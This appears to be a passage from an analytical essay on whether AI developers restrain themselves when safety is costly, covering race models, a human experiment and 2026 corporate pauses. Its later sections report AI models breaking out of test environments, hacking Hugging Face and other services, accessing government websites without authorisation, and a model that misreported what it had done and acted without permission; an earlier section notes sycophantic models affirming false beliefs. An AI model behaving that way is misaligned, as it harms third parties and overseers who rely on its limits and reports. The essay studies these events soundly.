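Meta's advertising sales in China give an idea of how much revenue restraint would cost. Chinese companies bought over $18 billion of advertising from Meta in 2024, all of it aimed at people abroad, since China bars its own citizens from Meta's platforms. About 19 per cent of this revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In the second half of the year, a special team at Meta cut the share to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent.

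If honest advertisers replaced none of the lost business, the team's work would have cost Meta about $1.8 billion over a full year. That is roughly 1 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue, but a large sum for one department to give up. The spokesman said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

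Meta did take other action. The spokesman said that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Meta's software bans an advertiser only when it puts the probability of fraud at 95 per cent or more, but the company also began to make suspects below that threshold bid more to win an advertising slot. When Meta tested this, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue slipped only slightly, because the company earned more from each suspect advertisement that it still sold. The safeguard costs Meta little, but it is uncomfortable because the company still makes money from people it suspects of fraud.

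### When the harm comes back

Meta paid more attention to scams when the victims were people it needed. In 2022, its staff concentrated on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or well-known brands. According to one document, these scams could upset public figures and advertisers, and so threaten revenue. But a document from 2023 suggests that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of users' valid reports of fraudulent messages. An ordinary user who has lost his savings has much less influence over the company than a celebrity who can take a large audience to another platform.

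Fear of regulators had a similar effect. In late 2024, Meta's executives proposed focusing enforcement on countries where they expected regulators to act soon, and planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent to 5.8 per cent by 2027. The company appears to have acted where it expected *s* to rise, roughly as the restraint condition predicts.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot built into the social network X, is a clearer example of a company giving up a harmful feature. Around the turn of 2026, X users posted photographs of women and asked Grok to undress or humiliate the women in them. After a public outcry, xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Grok appeared to have stopped complying, although people still posted more than 15,000 such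 requests in March.

That first step deserves little credit, since it left the feature in place for anyone who paid, but within a week the company had gone further. Critics could put pressure on its brand, its public owner and its business in many countries. A nudify site can change its name, but its operators still lose something when larger companies turn against them. Searches of Apple's and Google's app stores easily turned up nudify apps in March 2026, but the same searches no longer returned them in June.

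Customers can punish a developer only for harm they notice. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but barely changed their scores on standard tests.

A company that trained a chatbot this way might please its users and see nothing wrong in its test results. The users might not notice a problem either, since flattery is pleasant and the harm from bad medical advice can take a long time to appear. The study measured errors, not sales, so it does not establish that warm chatbots are more profitable. But if they are, competition would do little to correct this kind of harm. In Tsoy's terms, the errors would be frequent but *b* would be small.

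### How much does safety cost?

The other half of the restraint condition is *g*, the profit a developer gives up. Part of *g* is the safety tax. If that tax is small, even a developer who bears little of the harm may be willing to pay it.

Early evidence was encouraging. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. This kind of alignment gave the developer a better product from a much smaller model. But OpenAI had hired the people who compared the answers, and they mostly judged how well the model followed instructions, which also makes a model more useful to fraudsters.

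More recent studies have measured the effects of particular safeguards, with varying results. The bias correction that Karvonen and Marks tested in 2025 lowered test scores only slightly, while those that Chand and colleagues tested the same year sometimes made models less coherent. Neither result is a good guide to the effects of a safeguard against requests for help with a pathogen, which might inconvenience a few biologists and go unnoticed by everyone else.

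Test scores are also a poor guide to what a developer earns. A model that scores 3 per cent lower on a general test may not lose any customers, while a filter that leaves every score unchanged can drive people away if it refuses too many innocent questions. A two-month delay in releasing a model could also reduce revenue without affecting its test scores.

Tsoy's model assumes that a firm has already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and that more safety data only helps the firm reach it. The only cost of additional safety is then the cost of collecting the data, so the model does not measure the tax. These assumptions may be realistic for a travel agency, whose customers want a chatbot that is both useful and correct. They would be less realistic for a company whose customers want what the safeguard forbids.

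Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, presents itself as more concerned with safety than its competitors, and its revenue has grown very fast. Its reputation for caution has not stopped it from finding customers and may have helped, since some businesses may prefer a supplier that seems unlikely to embarrass them.

But this is weak evidence. Anthropic's models are good at writing software, and many customers may buy them for that reason without considering safety. Demand for AI has grown so quickly that less cautious companies have done well too. Investors have also given Anthropic a lot of money, so it could afford a safety tax that would bankrupt a smaller firm. And nobody knows how much it would have earned if it had been less careful. To find out whether caution itself sells, someone would have to offer similar customers the same model at the same price, with and without a particular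 safeguard, and see which they bought.

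## Do races push careful developers to cut safety?

Tsoy's travel agencies gain nothing by being first, but an AI company might gain a great deal. If the first company to build a new kind of system takes most of the market, each month a company spends on testing gives its rivals more time to release first.

Most research on whether this pressure makes careful companies cut their testing uses mathematical models. Their results differ, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what the racers stand to lose.

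### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

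A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The number μ determines how much ability matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 0.5, the least able team can beat the most able one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps all its own. If μ is 10, dropping them all makes up for only a tenth of the gap in ability between the least and most able teams.

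Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was roughly true of AI research when they wrote, because people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, what happens when one lowers its level by a tiny amount ε?

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team gains ε*se*/μ.
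- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The team loses ε/*n*.

In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = μ/(*en*). Since *s* cannot exceed 1, the teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least *en*.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes only half the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither team is malicious, and both would prefer that they had each been careful. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk, while adding teams can raise it. When μ is 2 and enmity is full, two teams would take full precautions, but five would take only 40 per cent of the possible precautions and face a 60 per cent risk.

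### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Teams behave differently when they know their own or each other's capabilities. The table shows the result for two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Safety of the winning team | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0 |
| Their own capability | Half its capability | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 5/12 |

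A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, because it would otherwise probably lose. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the weaker team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. Two teams of almost equal ability will therefore take hardly any precautions, however capable they are.

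In the model, the safest of these conditions is always the one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More competitors can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, with μ = 10 and full enmity, the formulas give a risk of 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

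### Adding a team that takes no precautions

All of these teams want to avoid a disaster. The sceptic is more worried about a developer who doesn't care, so we can suppose that one of the two teams is indifferent to disaster and see what happens. This extension is ours, not Armstrong and colleagues'.

Let the reckless team always choose *s* = 0, and let nobody know any capabilities. The careful team now wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than *s*, which has a probability of (μ − *s*)²/(2μ²). If it loses, disaster is certain, so enmity no longer makes any difference. The careful team's expected payoff is therefore

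*s*(μ − *s*)²/(2μ²),

which is highest at *s* = μ/3 for any μ up to 3. Above that, full precautions are best.

At μ = 2, the careful team lowers its safety from 1 to 2/3. It has a 2/9 chance of winning and a 4/27 chance, about 15 per cent, of winning without a disaster. One reckless competitor raises the risk of disaster from zero to about 85 per cent.

The race pushes a careful developer to cut safety, but in this case the cut slightly reduces the danger to everyone. If the careful team had kept all its precautions, it would have won only one race in eight, and the risk would have been 87.5 per cent.

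The model produces such a bad result because it makes three assumptions. First, it assumes that the winner takes all. If the second team to finish could also sell its system, the careful team would have less reason to hurry. Second, it assumes that there is no defence, so every system that fails causes a disaster. If outsiders could contain nine failures in ten, and the careful team behaved as before, the risk would be about 8.5 per cent. Third, it assumes that every disaster is total. An 85 per cent chance of a smaller harm, such as somebody building a chatbot for phishing, is a risk we already live with.

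The reckless team is also as capable as the careful one, on average. If its capability ranged only from 0 to 1 while the careful team's still ranged from 0 to 2, the careful team would choose *s* = 0.75 and the risk would fall to about 72 per cent, which is still very high.

The model is too favorable to the careful team in one respect, because it leaves out the other team's system once the careful team has won. In reality, a saboteur who finished second could still use his system unless the winner or someone else stopped him.

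### When cutting corners pays every day

Real companies also sell products during the race, and they can change their minds about safety. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two companies over many rounds. In each round, each company develops its AI either safely, at a cost of 1 and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a speed of 1.5. The companies split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds.

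This gives the following payoffs per round to the company in the left-hand column:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A safe company with an unsafe rival, for example, gets 4 × 1/2.5 = 1.6 from the market and pays 1 for safety.

A company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But two unsafe companies also earn more than two safe ones, so each company's interest does not yet conflict with their shared interest.

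That changes when we add the finish. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, and a race at safe speed takes 100 rounds on average. A company that has developed its AI unsafely and wins may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. If the probability of this is 60 per cent, a company can expect these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
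| Company always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

The 51 is half the prize spread over 100 rounds, plus 1. The 61 is a 40 per cent chance of keeping both the whole prize, won one and a half times as fast, and 2.4 per round.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both choose to be unsafe and get a payoff of 31 each, when they could have had 51 each if both had been safe.

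Han and colleagues do not assume that companies calculate all this. In their model, a population of developers gradually copies whoever is doing well. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, the result depends on the risk of disaster:

- Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads, and the developers are better off for it.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development spreads even though the developers would all be better off safe.
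- Above 78 per cent, safe development spreads.

"Better off" here refers only to the developers. A disaster harms only the company that took the risk, so the model leaves out the harm to outsiders on which the sceptic's third premise depends. If we counted that harm, society would often want safety below 33 per cent too.

Copying the other player's last move does not help here, though it can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. A company that is unsafe from the start gets ahead in the first round, and by the time its rival copies it, the lead is enough to win the prize.

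### Sanctions and rewards between competitors

Han and colleagues then let safe companies sanction a rival that has just acted unsafely, which slows the rival but also slows the sanctioning company somewhat. In practice, a sanction might mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate.

Harsh sanctions can work even when they are inefficient. If a sanction slows both companies equally and stops the unsafe one, sanctioning beats unsafe development throughout the range from 33 to 78 per cent. Weaker sanctions help in only part of that range. When a harsh sanctioner meets an unsafe company, however, neither finishes the race.

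Sanctions reduce unsafe development most when they slow the rival a lot and put little burden on the developer imposing them. But such sanctions also suppress unsafe development when the risk is below 33 per cent, where developers as a group would have done better by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The alternative is to reward safe companies. A company might share knowledge or staff with a safe competitor, which speeds the competitor up and slows the giver down. In the model, rewards do not cause over-regulation, but companies that give them always do worse than safe companies that accept rewards and give none. The givers therefore stay rare, though they can still help safety spread if a reward speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3, the formula implies that companies that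 give rewards can displace unsafe ones once the risk of disaster passes 44 per cent. Safe companies that give no rewards need a risk of 78 per cent.

Sanctions usually reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, but Han and colleagues recommend rewards when a technology's risk is not yet known, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

Either response requires companies to see what their competitors are doing. A saboteur who works in secret gives them nothing to sanction.

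### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like this. Pairs of people played a similar race online for money. Each person represented a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The payoffs per round were those in the first of the two tables above, in units worth 2p each. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps.

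The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, but could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on which version of the game the pair played.

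The game's payoffs discourage reckless play but favour a player who is slightly less careful than their opponent. In the 90 per cent version, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 units each, and two who were always safe could expect 59. But a player whose rival was always safe needed only one unsafe choice to win. In a race of nine rounds, that choice would carry a 10 per cent risk of a setback and give the player an expected payoff of about 99 units.

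The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two versions.

Both of the main predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not make people choose more safely, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task were not more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people behaved in the first wave. Players in that version chose unsafe development significantly more often, so players were not simply ignoring the risk.

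Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. For a player who had been safe in the previous round and was neither ahead nor behind, the odds of being unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in that round (a regression coefficient of 0.64). That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

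The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. A simpler regression gives a coefficient of 0.86, a factor of 2.4. The preregistered kind of model, which accounts for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, gives only 0.28, a factor of 1.3, and that estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. So people probably did respond to their rivals, but perhaps only slightly.

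The evidence that falling behind leads people to make unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe choice, but this effect was significant only when the analysis controlled for their first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were behind were slightly less likely to make another.

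The experiment also differs from a real AI race in a way that matters for the sceptic's argument. Players who took risks endangered only their own winnings and could not harm anyone else. If strangers had also stood to lose money, some players might have been more careful, while others might have been less careful if the loss was not theirs.

Every player also had a rival, so we can't tell how safely the same people would have behaved without one. The players were members of the public competing for about the price of a coffee, whereas an AI company has lawyers, regulators, and employees who may object or resign. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results do not establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

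*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in place of people, using the same game and larger groups, and found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people did. Models would therefore make poor stand-ins for a company's management in such experiments, even though they cost less than human participants and don't drop out halfway.

### When restraint pays

The main objection to the sceptic is that racers who fear the same disaster have a reason to hold back together. This can happen in Han and colleagues' model. If we raise the risk of disaster from 60 to 70 per cent, an unsafe company with a safe rival gets about 46 per round, less than the 51 it would get by staying safe, so it no longer gains by cutting safety. But if its rival is unsafe, it still does better by being unsafe too (23 per round against 0.6).

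All-safe and all-unsafe are then both Nash equilibria, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), several scholars now think the race between states to build superintelligence has this form, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely. The paper models two states that can each race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

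Companies do not necessarily trust each other to develop AI safely, even when the payoffs would allow it. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe development still spreads at a risk of 70 per cent, because a company that stays safe loses almost everything if it wrongly trusts its rivals to do the same.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. We can read them against the table with a 60 per cent risk:

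- High trust: each company expects the other to stay safe.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if they cooperate, so the 51 is large.
- Low exposure: a company that is safe alone does not lose much, so the 0.6 is higher.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by cheating a safe rival, so the 61 is lower.
- Shared downside: both do badly if neither is safe, so the 31 is lower.

Exposure is the worst problem in that table because a safe company with an unsafe rival loses nearly all the value of the race. A second prize would help, as would a slower market in which a company could spend six months on testing and still find customers.

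Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always very valuable. A company that comes later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They cite studies arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. An AI race may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely, and one with a large lead would have less reason to give up safety for speed. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

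They also assume for most of the paper, without believing it, that companies care only about profit. They worry that treating companies this way may be self-fulfilling, because trust becomes much harder to build if every manager is sure that competitors will cut corners.

A more recent paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that care only about profit and can watch and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger as long as this knowledge is sufficient for the leading firm's level of capability. Once that firm's capability exceeds this level, a disaster could happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

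An invented example shows why a firm might want to slow down. Suppose two firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, and their profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race. If both go only as fast as safety knowledge advances, which is half of full speed, profits grow by 5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster. Each firm is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current annual profit. If both race and the risk of disaster is *h* per year, each is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*) times its profit. That is about 14 times at an annual risk of 2 per cent and under 7 times at 10 per cent. Both firms are therefore better off racing if the risk is below 5 per cent, and better off keeping pace with safety if it is higher.

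Even if both firms would be better off holding back, one may still cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high. At risk levels in between, both are equilibria, and a firm may hold back because it expects that trying to get ahead would start a race it would rather avoid.

Their model also offers some support for safety research. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, though it never rules out a race at intermediate levels of risk. But the model assumes that new safety knowledge protects everyone at once, whichever firm is ahead, that neither firm can ignore it, and that adopting it costs nothing. A sceptic who accepts premises 1 and 2 would reject these assumptions.

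In this model, pacing becomes harder if a firm can hide what it has built until release, because it can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. By contrast, knowledge was dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team chose its level of safety once and could not respond to what the others did. Companies can respond, so openness about their capabilities seems more likely to help than to harm, at least where they already want to avoid a disaster.

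Other models give less hopeful results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies, each maximising its own capability minus a multiple of the other's. Alignment work slows growth, so both do as little of it as they can get away with. This result follows almost directly from the goal they are given, which has no term for a disaster. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment is a future one, and a government that believes this probably would race.

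Fear of disaster does not always stop a race either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. One reason could be that a firm which dropped out would still suffer if a rival's system caused a catastrophe.

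So whether to race depends a great deal on how likely developers think a disaster is and whether they expect it to affect them. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates with sliders, and people who enter different numbers may reasonably disagree about whether to race.

This is a serious objection to the competitive version of the sceptic's argument, but not to the version about malice, because a saboteur wants the disaster.

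### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and use AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carried on as before. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion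 in financial losses, so the estimate covers events far short of human extinction.

The experts thought that practical, affordable countermeasures would reduce this chance to 7 per cent. Five other risks stayed above 10 per cent even with such measures. These estimates suggest that the experts do not regard races as unstoppable. However, Saeri and colleagues let each expert imagine the measures, so some may have pictured a voluntary code and others a treaty.

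These numbers are opinions, and they may be too high. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. People who agree to join a survey on AI risk may also be more concerned than their colleagues. In earlier studies, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records have.

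## What have AI companies done when safety cost them time or money?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to relax their safety rules if competitors are less careful. In 2026 both also stopped training runs and held back models, and gave something up by doing so. Race models can explain either kind of behaviour, depending on how likely the companies think a disaster is, so it matters what they gave up in each decision and what prompted it.

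### Promises that depend on rivals

From September 2023, Anthropic had a policy of matching its safeguards to its models' abilities. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. This closely resembles the competitive version of the sceptic's argument. But Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected less careful rivals to press ahead, and it admits that this situation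 "has not yet arisen".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model already has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are as good. Neither commitment applies if even one careless rival is level with it, which is the case the sceptic worries about.

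When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research institute RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

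The safeguards Anthropic had already introduced were much cheaper. In May 2025 it began filtering out requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it called "reasonable costs", and it kept those protections in the new policy. So Anthropic kept its promise while that was affordable and withdrew it before the more expensive safeguards were due.

The promise had always been conditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks, at least on paper, within months of the first version, and some companies later built similar filters against bioweapons. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit for this, but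 it is some evidence that companies copy each other's precautions as well as their shortcuts.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its rules conditional on its rivals' conduct. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The full text of the *Preparedness Framework* is more restrictive than that line suggests. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a system. It could then lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it acknowledged the change publicly, and if its safeguards remained more protective than the rival's.

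Two companies that both followed this clause could not push each other into weaker and weaker safeguards, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. A rival with no safeguards is more of a problem, because OpenAI would need very little to stay more protective than that rival. The more danger the rival had already created, the easier it would be to argue that OpenAI was not adding much. OpenAI would also judge whether it had met its own conditions.

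A change in what a company does is stronger evidence than a clause it may never use. At about the same time, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. That looks like an effect of competition, but OpenAI was also moving to automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and a shorter review is not necessarily worse.

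### Restraint after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their controlled environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later found that the models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

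OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work one job at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

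OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it quantified only one part of the cost. It now uses other AI systems to monitor models during training and testing, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models themselves. OpenAI says this figure varies a lot between jobs, but it is one of the few published measurements of how much a safety measure adds to a developer's costs.

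Anthropic did not immediately follow. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it applied the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies had swapped their usual roles. Yet Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

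According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a security test because of a faulty configuration. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

OpenAI's August measures soon failed. About three weeks after the company restarted the large training run, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. The company had also just disclosed that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

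During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI used the pause to fix the problems it had found, which may also have protected other Brotli users.

The companies needed little altruism to do this, because a company whose software breaks into other businesses bears much of the harm itself. It can expect lawsuits, angry customers and political attention, and it may also lose staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The condition for restraint set out earlier implies that companies will hold back in these circumstances.

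### Restraint before an incident

Some decisions came before the model involved had harmed anyone. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

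OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. The company had not previously announced a release date, so the 27 days don't show how long the delay was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the harmful requests in a set of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the July attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they compare two models rather than one model before and after the delay, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the delay.

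The release also had drawbacks for customers. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and warned that Astra's monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A month later OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

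This is better evidence of restraint than a paused training run, because the model was nearly ready to sell. But OpenAI probably gave up less than it appears, because few businesses want an assistant that misreports its work and uses outside services without asking, and the company intended to move on to models it expected to be more capable anyway. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and a reputation for caution may have been useful at that meeting.

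The longest announced delay is Anthropic's, at six weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to help develop later models.

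Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security, alignment and monitoring work. Dozens of people had already moved from teams that build and run models, and well over 100 were to move in all. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was still unsatisfactory in January.

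Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising about $81 billion. Its new shareholders might resent a delay, but the company had plenty of money to pay for one.

Anthropic chose to slow down nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, which few people would have predicted from its February policy. As written then, the policy's commitments about competitors required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or if all its main rivals were already well protected. The weaker policy did not prevent the later slowdown, but it left the decision entirely to the company's management.

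Even this case is hard to call independent of the July attack. By November every large developer had seen what could go wrong, and Anthropic's own models had been involved in several incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar but earlier and smaller case, in which the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI acted before any known harm to the public, but only after the model had misbehaved inside the company.

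### Agreeing to slow down

By mid-August, all the leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is a much smaller commitment than promising to slow down. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but that "neither is stopping".

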